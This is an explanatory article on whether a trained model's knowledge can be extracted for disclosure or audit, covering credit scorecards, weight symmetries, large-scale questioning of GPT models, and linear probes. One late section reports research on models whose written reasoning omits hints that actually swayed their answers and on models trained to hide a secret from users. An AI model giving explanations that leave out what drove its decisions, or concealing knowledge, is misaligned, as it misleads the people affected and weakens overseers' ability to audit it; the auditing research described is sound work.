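# Whether a trained model's learned knowledge can be separated from its weights for disclosure or audit

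## What has a trained model learned, and where is it kept?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. A programmer writes the general form of a calculation but leaves its numbers open. An automatic procedure called training then compares the program's outputs on the examples with the desired outputs and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. A small credit model may have a dozen weights, while a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, often has billions. A large language model works by continuing a text one piece at a time.

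A trained model can work very well, but nobody can open its file of weights and look up what it has learned about late payments or French geography. Someone a bank has turned down, a regulator, a court, or an author who suspects copying may want to know what the model has learned, while its owner does not want to hand over the file. Whether the learned content can be separated from the weights depends on what that content is and where it is stored.

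A finished model has several parts that are easy to confuse. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how many units are in each layer, and how they are connected. The source code is the program that trains the model or runs it once trained. Both exist before training begins, and the same code can produce a credit model or a spam filter, depending on the training examples. Publishing the source code therefore discloses how the model learned, but not what it learned. The training data reveal more, since the model learned from them, but they do not show what it retained. Training twice on the same examples in a different order usually produces different weights. Activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing an input, show how the learned content applies to that input only, and are replaced when the network processes the next one.

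A model's weights, or parameters, encode what it learned in training, according to a 2024 report on openly released models by NTIA, the US government's advisory agency on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA adds that data, architecture and training procedure also affect how well the model performs. The weights are meaningless without the architecture, which specifies what each number multiplies.

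### A scorecard and a small network

In some models the weights are perfectly readable. Lenders have long used scorecards, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, describes as linear models that give points to each feature of a case. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, trained one on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It estimates the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. It has five factors, but for an applicant with fewer than eight open credit lines and loans, and no real estate loan, two of them contribute nothing. Three remain:

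| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use, rounded to a tenth and capped at 1.5 | 10 × the share |
| Any previous delinquency | +9 |
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |

A second table converts the total into a risk: 2.8% for nine points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14 points, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% for 25 or more. An applicant of 40 who uses half the credit limit and once fell behind on payments scores 5 + 9 = 14. That means a risk of 14.0%, so a lender with a 10% cut-off would flag the application. The applicant can see that without the old delinquency the score would be 5 and the risk 2.8%. A regulator who objects to the use of age can see that age counts, and by how much. The weights here are 10, 9 and −2, and they are the model's rules, so disclosing the model also explains it.

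Now take a neural network that does a similar job with two inputs: *u*, the share of the credit limit in use, and *d*, which is 1 for a borrower with a past delinquency and 0 otherwise. Between input and output sit two hidden units, A and B. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The numbers are invented for illustration:

- A = max(0, 4*u* + 2*d* − 1)
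- B = max(0, 2*u* − 3*d* + 1)
- score = 3A − 2B, where a higher score means a riskier borrower

The effect of credit use on the score depends on whether the borrower has a past delinquency and how much credit they already use. For a borrower with a past delinquency, B stays at zero for any use up to the credit limit, and each additional tenth of the limit used adds 1.2 to the score. For a borrower with a clean record who uses more than a quarter of the limit, both units are active and each additional tenth adds 0.8. For a borrower with a clean record who uses less than a quarter, A is at zero and each additional tenth lowers the score by 0.4. None of these changes corresponds to the weight of 4 that links credit use to A.

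A patient reader can still work through the cases with eight weights, but real lenders' models are too large for that. Many use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) points out that this leaves no table of coefficients to give a regulator. Lenders accept this because such ensembles are more accurate at ranking borrowers. The paper cites a benchmark of 41 methods in which they beat the standard statistical method by three to five points on a hundred-point scale. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), 54% of European banks were using AI in credit scoring or assessment in November 2024, but logistic regression, the readable method behind most scorecards, and its close relatives still dominated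 the estimation of default risk.

### Swapping the hidden units

The small network also shows that different lists of weights can produce the same scores. Listed in order (A's three numbers, B's three, then the two that form the score), its weights are 4, 2, −1, 2, −3, 1, 3, −2. Suppose an engineer puts B first and A second, and moves their connections with them. The list becomes 2, −3, 1, 4, 2, −1, −2, 3. Every position now holds a different number, but every borrower gets the same score as before.

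The scores stay the same because the output is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula, along with another way to change the weights of units like these without changing the output. If we double the weights leading into A, to 8, 4 and −2, and halve the weight leading out of it, to 1.5, again no score changes. Any positive factor would work in place of two, so infinitely many lists of weights produce the same credit model.

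Reordering units alone gives an enormous number of equivalent sets of weights. A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings, which is 2 for two units and 3,628,800 for ten, and the counts for separate layers multiply. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces the result to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same symmetry for image networks and for self-attention, the mechanism at the core of language models.

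Different lists of weights can produce the same outputs, so a model's learned content belongs to the whole family of such lists rather than to any one of them. Comparing two files number by number therefore cannot settle whether they hold the same content. This gives only a little encouragement to anyone who hopes to separate knowledge from weights, because each list is as unreadable as the next, and knowing that the content survives a reshuffle of the weights gives no way to list it. Writing out the outputs themselves would not help either, because there are too many possible inputs. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 inputs of just ten tokens.

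### Facts, rules, concepts, skills and memorised text

A trained model can learn quite different kinds of things. A fact is a single piece of information, such as the capital of France. A decision rule links conditions to an outcome, as in "a past delinquency adds nine points". A concept is a category that many cases share, such as a cat, a contract or a risky borrower. A skill is an ability, such as translating or adding. Memorised text is a passage from the training data that the model can reproduce word for word.

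A trained model keeps both general rules and isolated facts in the same weights. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with English verbs. A model can get from "jump" to "jumped" by a rule, but it has to store "went" as the past tense of "go". In their mathematical model, most training examples have a label that follows a hidden rule, and the rest have a random label, which stands for an isolated fact. The same trained predictor must apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels for the old ones. With enough spare capacity it can do both, though how well depends on the type of model and on how strongly the training penalises large weights.

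They also ask whether the "facts" are simply errors in the data. To the learner, a true exception and a typing mistake look the same, and only an evaluator with outside information can tell them apart. A perfect printout of everything a model had memorised would therefore still not show which entries were true.

There is some evidence that models use their weights differently for different kinds of content. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights and public training data. They counted a training passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, produced the next 48 exactly. They split the weight matrices into components and ranked these by curvature, which is how sharply the model's errors, averaged over many examples, grow when the weights are changed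 in that direction. At one layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

Removing the low-curvature components suppressed the recitation. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but logical reasoning held up, as did answering factual questions with the source text supplied. This puts facts somewhere between recitation and reasoning, plausibly because a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" is specific but not tied to any one sentence. The result is only suggestive for disclosure, because the edit reduces a whole kind of content at once, and Merullo and colleagues think that memorised material is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through the weights.

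### Explicit and implicit knowledge

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls knowledge explicit when, like the scorecard's, it exists in a medium separable from the system that produced it, where people can read, cite and revise it directly. Knowledge is implicit when, like the network's, it exists only in a model's weights or activations. The paper lists six things people can do with explicit knowledge but only to a limited extent or not at all with implicit knowledge: inspect it, correct one item without retraining a model, combine items into longer arguments, pass it to another system or person, test it against new data, and trace it to a source.

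Gao and colleagues want each unit of knowledge to include its content, the form in which it is stored, the conditions under which it holds, where it came from, and how well confirmed it is, so a bare sentence is not enough. One of their examples, for AI agents that shop online, is to check the order history before trying again when a checkout request times out after payment. A log of the agent's clicks does not count as knowledge under their definition, and neither does a confident prediction. A database of numerical vectors outside the model also fails the definition if nobody can read the entries, even if engineers can update it freely.

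*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, defines explicit knowledge as whatever one can quickly and reliably get out of a language model by asking it. It defines implicit knowledge as whatever any algorithm can work out from the probabilities the model assigns to texts. Other researchers use these terms differently. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge is large. A researcher with direct access to the probabilities can immediately read off how likely the model is to produce a given passage, while someone who can only collect answers would have to wait for the passage to turn up. If the passage has 48 tokens and each has a one-in-two chance, that takes about 280 trillion attempts on average. Further training can also reduce what a model will answer, for instance by teaching it to refuse questions that the original version would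 have answered.

The definition of Gao and colleagues is more useful for disclosure. A chatbot may give an answer today and refuse to give it tomorrow, so a regulator can't put the answer on file until somebody has written it down with its source and conditions. But the gap that Hongler and colleagues describe is a warning to anyone who plans to find out what a model contains by asking it questions.

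Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes the notion of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system tacitly knows a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it but the rule corresponds to a real structure inside it that causes its behaviour. An observer can read explicit rules directly off a system, while tacit ones take interpretation. Merely conforming to a rule is weaker than both. For example, if a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs without error, its behaviour may fit "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" and "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog" equally well. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils would show which rule better describes its behaviour, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour. Budding also allows that some structures may influence the output without matching any description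 in human terms.

### What separation could mean

People who ask for a model's knowledge "without the model" may be asking for different things. The most literal request is to write out what the weights hold as facts, rules or concepts, while the weights stay where they are. Engineers more often want to transfer the knowledge so that another model can do the same work. They can do this by distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. The knowledge is no more readable in the second model, because it is still stored as weights, but distillation does show that it can exist outside the original weights.

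From the start, a developer can also keep the knowledge separate, in a scorecard or in a database that the model consults. Gao and colleagues propose this as a principle, saying that a model's parameters should not be the only authoritative copy of what it contains. Kanziga and colleagues separate only part of the knowledge. They keep a readable scorecard, add a correction from boosted trees, and compute for each person how much of the result comes from the scorecard. On a Taiwanese dataset of credit card customers, the combination ranked people as well as boosted trees did alone, but the scorecard supplied at least nine tenths of the result in only 6.3% of cases.

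A different aim is to check a model without seeing its knowledge. An auditor might establish that a credit model makes the same share of mistakes for women and men without learning any of the rules it follows. This separates nothing from the weights, but it may be all the auditor wants to know.

### Three tests for a disclosure

When an owner hands over something in place of the weights, it is fair to ask how well it matches the model, how much it covers, and whether anyone can check it.

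Fidelity is how often the disclosed account agrees with the model. Suppose a bank describes the two-unit network as "heavier use of credit raises the risk score". That is right for everyone except clean borrowers below a quarter of their limit. If those borrowers are 30% of customers, fidelity is 70%, and the errors all fall on the most cautious customers rather than a random sample. Fidelity also differs from truth. Gao and colleagues note that when a model is wrong about the world, a rule that describes the model correctly will be wrong too. Such a rule is often the one an auditor most wants to see. A high fidelity figure also depends on which cases were used to calculate it. Budding retells the story of an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because the horse pictures in its dataset carried a watermark. The summary "it recognises horses" would have had perfect fidelity on those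 pictures.

Completeness is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how much there is to disclose. Chi and Birbil's scorecard consists of five rows and a table of risks. Nobody has such an inventory for a neural network, so an owner could disclose a thousand true rules without anyone knowing whether a thousand or a million more are missing. Memorised text is a partial exception, because someone with the training data can prompt the model with the opening of every passage and count how many it continues word for word. This count misses text that the model reproduces only in response to other prompts.

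An account is verifiable if a person who does not trust the owner can confirm it. An applicant can recompute a scorecard result by hand, but has to trust that the bank uses this scorecard and uses it for everyone. Kanziga and colleagues cite findings that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for producing explanations after the fact, can give materially different explanations after small changes to the input or the sampling, which leaves an outsider with little to confirm.

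The tests of fidelity and completeness only make sense for an account that its reader can understand. A full copy of the weights and architecture would score perfectly on both, but a rejected applicant would learn nothing from it.

### Who needs what

The rejected applicant needs the least material, but it must be the most precise. It should explain why this one decision was made and what would have changed it. High average fidelity doesn't help if the account of this decision is wrong. Kanziga and colleagues found that some groups may also get good reasons less often than others. In survey data from four East African countries, where the model predicted who had a bank account, rural respondents fell into the least readable class of decisions 18 percentage points more often than urban ones, and people with primary schooling or less 32 points more often than the better educated. Part of that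 gap may come from the measure itself. It compares the scorecard's probability with the size of the correction, so people with a low scorecard probability fall into the least readable class more easily.

A regulator cares more about the overall pattern of decisions than about any one applicant. It wants to know which factors count, whether forbidden factors influence decisions through substitutes, and how errors are distributed across groups. For this purpose, a complete and verifiable account matters more than a polished explanation of any single case. Verifiability matters because the regulated company supplies the account.

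A rights holder such as an author wants to know only whether a model contains a particular book, not what decision rules it has learned. The author owns the text, so they can test this by giving a public chatbot the opening lines. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the model contains the book, but a refusal proves little because the passage may still be in the weights.

The public and journalists mostly need general documentation of what data a model was trained on, what it is for, and where it fails. NTIA points to model cards, which are standard summaries of a model, and data sheets, which are standard summaries of its training data. A developer can publish both without releasing the weights. They describe the model from the outside and don't list what it learned.

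The owner, in opposition to all these, may regard the weights as a trade secret. Developers also have a practical reason for caution, because they cannot call weights back after releasing them, and people who have downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

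## Can a model's knowledge be written down by questioning it?

The simplest way to find out what a model contains is to ask it questions and record the answers. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, so a journalist with an ordinary account can do it without the owner's help. Since 2019, researchers have gone from short lists of test questions to databases of a hundred million statements.

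Petroni and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with LAMA, a set of about 50,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences made from fact databases and question collections. Each sentence, such as "The capital of France is ___", tests one fact, and a model's score is the share of blanks it fills correctly. Many similar tests followed. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, object that a fixed list can reveal only the knowledge its author thought to ask about. Wikidata, the public database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, had no field for hobbies, so a test drawn from it would have missed the roughly 24,000 statements about people's hobbies later found in a small OpenAI model.

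### Letting the answers supply the questions

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found those hobbies in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* by using each answer to generate the next questions. Their method, GPTKB, starts from a single name, the seed. They chose Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined interlinked documents in 1945, and asked GPT-4o-mini for everything it knew about him as triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). In the prompt, they suggested 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and asked for an empty list if the model did not know the subject.

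Hu and colleagues used a second prompt to have the model separate the objects that name a particular thing, such as MIT, from dates, phrases and other plain values. Each new name became a subject in the next round. The crawl reached MIT after one round, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. They stopped it at the tenth level.

The raw output was full of duplicates, since a model may write "instanceOf" in one answer and "isA" in the next. A clustering program merged rare relation names into more common ones with a similar meaning, which reduced the number of names from 788,000 to 567,000. The same program reduced the categories of things from 103,000 to 4,715, and the model arranged these in a hierarchy. Two entries for people were merged if they had the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their triples in common. Other kinds of duplicates remained, so the river Elbe has five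 entries, three listing its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091.

The finished database holds 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The run took 27 hours and cost $3,500 including trials. The prompt's wording probably shaped the result, because 860,000 entities have ten triples and another 66,000 have fifty, and the prompt mentions both numbers.

### How much of the database is true?

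To check accuracy, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples, searched the web for each one, and had another model compare it with the top five results. The model rated 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. The search results are consistent with a plausible triple but do not confirm it, so for most of the database, the check did not settle whether the statements are right.

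The group has since repeated the exercise on stronger models, questioning GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and GPT-5.1 in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). The accuracy figures below all come from automated checks of 1,000 triples.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
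| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | (not a category) | 1.2% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

People who checked 200 of the GPT-5.1 triples by hand found 94.5% true. But part of the improvement comes from the 2026 version giving every entity an identifier and a short description, which distinguish Munich the city from *Munich* the film. The database lists 365 members of the eurozone when entities are identified by spelling alone, and 30 when descriptions are included. The real number is 21. The descriptions also help whoever checks the triples. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the automated judge could not see the subject's description, the share it rated true fell to 80.0%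 and the share it rated false rose to 7.7%, much closer to the result for GPT-4.1.

All these percentages measure whether the triples are true, but fidelity also depends on whether an error comes from the model or from the clean-up. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from the GPT-4.1 database that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the model had attached the wrong object to a real subject, such as placing William McKinley in Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of the 17th. In nine others, the relation made no sense, such as a television series whose "method" is its catalogue number in a film database. They suspect that merging relation names caused these nine errors, in which case the errors did not come from GPT-4.1.

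The GPTKB 2.0 website shows how each entry was produced, including the chain of questions that led to it and the other entities the program considered. Readers can therefore check the questioning, but the triples include no evidence for the facts. They do not meet Gao and colleagues' requirement that explicit knowledge be traceable to a source.

### Running the crawl again

*Epistemic Twins* (Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes building readable approximations of this kind for auditing models, and suggests that developers ship them with models, much like model cards. For that to work, a second crawl of the same model should give much the same result as the first. Nobody has tried repeating a crawl at full scale. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) notes that researchers ran each of the three large crawls only once, from one seed and in one language.

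In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested the method on subjects small enough for a run to finish: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40 German share index. With GPT-4.1-mini, all 30 English runs stopped on their own when no new names turned up. A Babylon run took about three hours and found about 1,670 entities on average. Starting from a different seed made almost no difference.

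Changing the language made a large difference. The Italian, German and French crawls of Babylon were still running after 96 hours, mainly because the model kept producing longer names for things it had already listed, such as "Elam's government during the Babylonian period" after "Elam's government". The Turkish crawl ended with 412 entities, while the Italian one had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. Two of five other models finished the crawl in English. Among the others, Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, most of them invented, and the small European model Teuken got stuck adding syllables to the name of a Babylonian king.

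A model that finishes a crawl once may not finish under slightly different conditions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b completed its Babylon crawls in about an hour with 960 entities. When Giordano and colleagues tried the same model and topic in 2026, but used a different model to pick out the names, the crawl had found 7,129 entities and was still running at the six-hour limit. The size of such a database is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows.

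To compare the contents of two runs, Giordano and Razniewski used the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of items that two lists A and B share, divided by the number of different items on the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In their example, one run returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Only one of the four different spellings, Hammurabi, is on both lists, so the similarity is 1/4, or 0.25. Matching by meaning also pairs the two names for the temple, so two thirds of the first list and all of the second have a partner, which averages 83.3%.

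The average Jaccard similarity was 0.33 for the real Babylon runs, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the share index. The runs differed this much even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero.

An overlap of one third means that two lists of equal length share half their names, rather than a third. If each list has *n* names and they share *k* of them, the similarity is *k*/(2*n* − *k*), which equals one third when *k* is half of *n*. Two Babylon runs with 1,670 names each would therefore share about 835, and each would have about 835 that are not in the other.

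Half is still a large loss, and different spellings explain only a small part of it. When Giordano and Razniewski compared two of the runs, 1,060 names appeared only in the first, and just 152 of these had a close match in meaning in the second. They looked into 20 of the missing names and found that the second run had usually never reached the entity that led to the name in the first. The model may well have known something about these names but was not asked about them in the second run.

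A name's absence from one crawl is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing on it. Presence is better evidence, since it at least shows that the model can produce the entry. Two auditors who honestly follow the same procedure could file lists that differ in half their entries, and an owner could run the crawl ten times and submit the most flattering list. The amount of detail about a name also varies between runs. Hammurabi had 14 triples in one run and 40 in another, including all of the 14.

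Keeping only the entries that recur across runs makes the result more stable but less complete. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the names that three runs had in common, the share of close matches between the lists was 75%, compared with 58.3% for single runs. But each list shrank to between 564 and 689 names. Obscure entries are the most likely to be dropped: 48.7% of the names missing from Wikidata had a close match in another run, compared with 72.3% of the best-documented ones. An auditor who wants to know what a model contains about little-known people would do better to combine the names from all the runs and accept more noise.

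### What the questions miss

Asking directly about a person or a book avoids the broken chains, but a model may give some facts only when the question names the item that came first in the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, described how models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text because most facts are rare. They reduced it by also training on the text backwards, with names left intact.

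The GPTKB databases show the same one-sidedness. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, yet only 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples from GPT-4o-mini (about 2.5%) also appear in reverse. For GPT-4.1 the figure is 16%. The reverse triples might be missing only because the crawl didn't include those questions, so Ghosh and colleagues put 100 of them to GPT-4.1 directly. It gave the expected spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a made-up answer the rest of the time. Someone who wants to know what a model contains about a private individual may therefore have to ask about that person's more famous relatives.

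Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how the question is worded. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, count a fact as known if at least one prompt gets the right answer. By this standard, an auditor can never fully show that a model doesn't know a fact, because there is always another prompt to try. In one of their tests, a Llama model with eight billion weights answered 28.25% of factual questions correctly, and a different style of prompt raised this to 41.55% with the weights unchanged.

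Questioning a model can also produce answers that don't reflect any knowledge. GPT-4o-mini supplied facts about fictional characters called Agent 71 and Agent 72, apparently by counting upwards. In longer texts, claims often can't be verified. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports a check of a random sample, which found evidence for 68.4% of the claims and against 1.2%, but could not settle the remaining 30.5%.

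Empty answers are hard to interpret too. GPT-4o-mini returned nothing for about half of the 5.8 million names in the first crawl. The prompt asked for an empty list if the model did not know the subject or if the subject was not a name, so the two cases look alike. A model trained by its developer to avoid a subject may give the same reply. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also reports cases where a distinction is present in a model's activations but suppressed in its answer.

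This matters most for personal data. Ghosh and colleagues found only two phone numbers and one email address in the GPT-4.1 entries for 1.2 million people, and concluded that the database contains virtually no sensitive information. But the crawl asked for encyclopedic facts, so a prompt designed to extract contact details might still succeed. The researchers caution that their analysis gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

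A model also cannot simply report what it knows. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it did not "know" any. When asked whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it answered Chinese, but the database has more than three times as many Canadian entries as Chinese ones.

Counting entries in a database is more informative than asking the model, but the counts can also mislead. In the GPT-4o-mini database, the "gender" field lists 15,000 women and 8,000 men, yet first names suggest that 47% of the people are men and 37% are women. The field is missing for most people, so it mainly shows whose gender the model tends to include. A regulator who used it to measure coverage by sex would wrongly conclude that the model covers women better than men.

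### Is there anything to check completeness against?

There is no inventory of a model's knowledge to measure a crawl against, so Giordano and Razniewski (2026) use the public record as a substitute in *Beyond Questions*. Their benchmark, BeQu, covers 10,000 subjects with Wikipedia articles and includes up to 20 web documents about each. They ask a model for everything it knows about each subject and calculate two figures. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the documents support, and recall is the share of the facts drawn from the documents that the model's statements cover. The benchmark also includes 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events, for which the correct number of statements is zero.

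The documents are themselves incomplete. On a sample of 100 subjects, 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. A true statement may therefore lack support because the collection is too small. A more basic problem with using recall to measure disclosure is that it measures how much of the web's information the model produces. If the model doesn't produce a fact, it may never have learned it, or may have learned it and failed to produce it.

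Researchers can better test what questioning reveals by controlling what a model learns. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test of the reversal curse that uses invented celebrities. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the experimenters paired them at random, so the facts could not come from earlier training. Some training sentences start with the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others start with the description, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Because the experimenters know every fact they taught and in which order, they can ask for the description given the name, and for the name given the description, and see which questions fail.

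Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, did something similar with real facts. They marked where each person, place or thing appears in the English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models on the text, with up to a billion weights each. The marks include indirect mentions, such as "the team" where the context makes clear that it means the Buffalo Bills. Researchers can use the marks, which were left out of the training text, to find every passage about a subject and when in training a model processed it.

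The LMEnt models correctly answered 7.4% of a standard set of factual questions, and 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. Questioning such a model would therefore give a fair picture of common facts and miss most of the rare ones. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models forget facts during training, including frequent ones. A complete index of the training text therefore sets an upper limit on the facts a model could have taken from it, but finding out what the model retained requires another method. These models are also very small by current standards, and few commercial developers publish their training text, let alone annotate it.

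### Asking for reasons and secrets

A rejected loan applicant wants a reason for the decision more than a list of facts. A language model will give a reason if asked, and many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But the stated reason is also an output of the model, and it may leave out what drove the decision.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version in which researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

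*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments of this kind, which found that cues in the prompt systematically swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In a later comparison, three models built to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, gave substantially more faithful explanations than ordinary models. However, the comparison used only one set of exam questions and only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user.

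The 2025 paper disputes the usual way of scoring these tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for the hint's wording can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. This is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithful reasoning. But an explanation that omits the decisive factor is of little use to the applicant, even if the rest is accurate. *Lie to Me* similarly reports that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

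A developer can also deliberately make a model leave something out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to keep a secret, which in one family concerned the user's gender. The researchers tested some techniques for uncovering the secret that needed only black-box access and others that needed white-box access, the ability to inspect and experiment on the weights and activations. Techniques of both kinds made auditors more likely to discover the secret. The researchers could check the auditors' guesses because they had planted the secrets. With an unfamiliar model, nobody has the answers to check against, and an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model has no secret or is hiding it well.

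## Can the knowledge be read from inside the network?

A researcher who has a model's weights (white-box access) can examine its internals instead of asking it questions. They can run the model on a text, record the activations at any layer, change some of them and see how this affects the output. The field that tries to interpret these activations is called mechanistic interpretability. Its methods produce results ranging from a single yes or no to a paragraph of English.

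### Linear probes

The simplest method is the linear probe. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. Call this list *h*. To find out whether *h* contains some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is about the past, a researcher collects texts labelled yes or no and fits one weight for every number in the list, so that

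p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out close to 1 for the yes cases and close to 0 for the rest. Here w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output is one probability for one question. The usual test is how often the probe is right on examples that played no part in the fitting.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could still reconstruct many human chess concepts from its activations, although the reconstruction tended to be incomplete.

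An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Tacit knowledge in Budding's sense requires that use, and researchers can test for it by pushing the activations in the direction w and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Like fixed question lists such as LAMA, probes find only what their makers thought to look for.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not produce

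In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to measure how much factual knowledge a model holds beyond what it expresses. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with seven to nine billion weights. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer from their dataset if it was missing, and had another model mark the drawn answers right or wrong.

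They then ranked the answers and counted how often a right one came above a wrong one:

K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

They ranked answers by three external scores, which use only the probabilities a model assigns to words. These were the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe they had fitted to the model's activations on other questions.

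One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma model gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
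| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing the answer orders three of them correctly, so K is 0.375. The "True" question orders five correctly, and the probe orders all eight.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

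A crawl like GPTKB would therefore miss some facts however often an auditor repeated it. The probe doesn't reveal those facts either, because Gekhman and colleagues supplied the correct answer from their dataset and the probe only identified it as correct. It might help someone check whether a model holds a particular fact, such as a private address, but it can't produce a list of what the model knows. The probe is also far from perfect. When it chose among the models' own answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The experiment used one wording per question and fairly small models, so the size of the gap in today's largest models is unknown.

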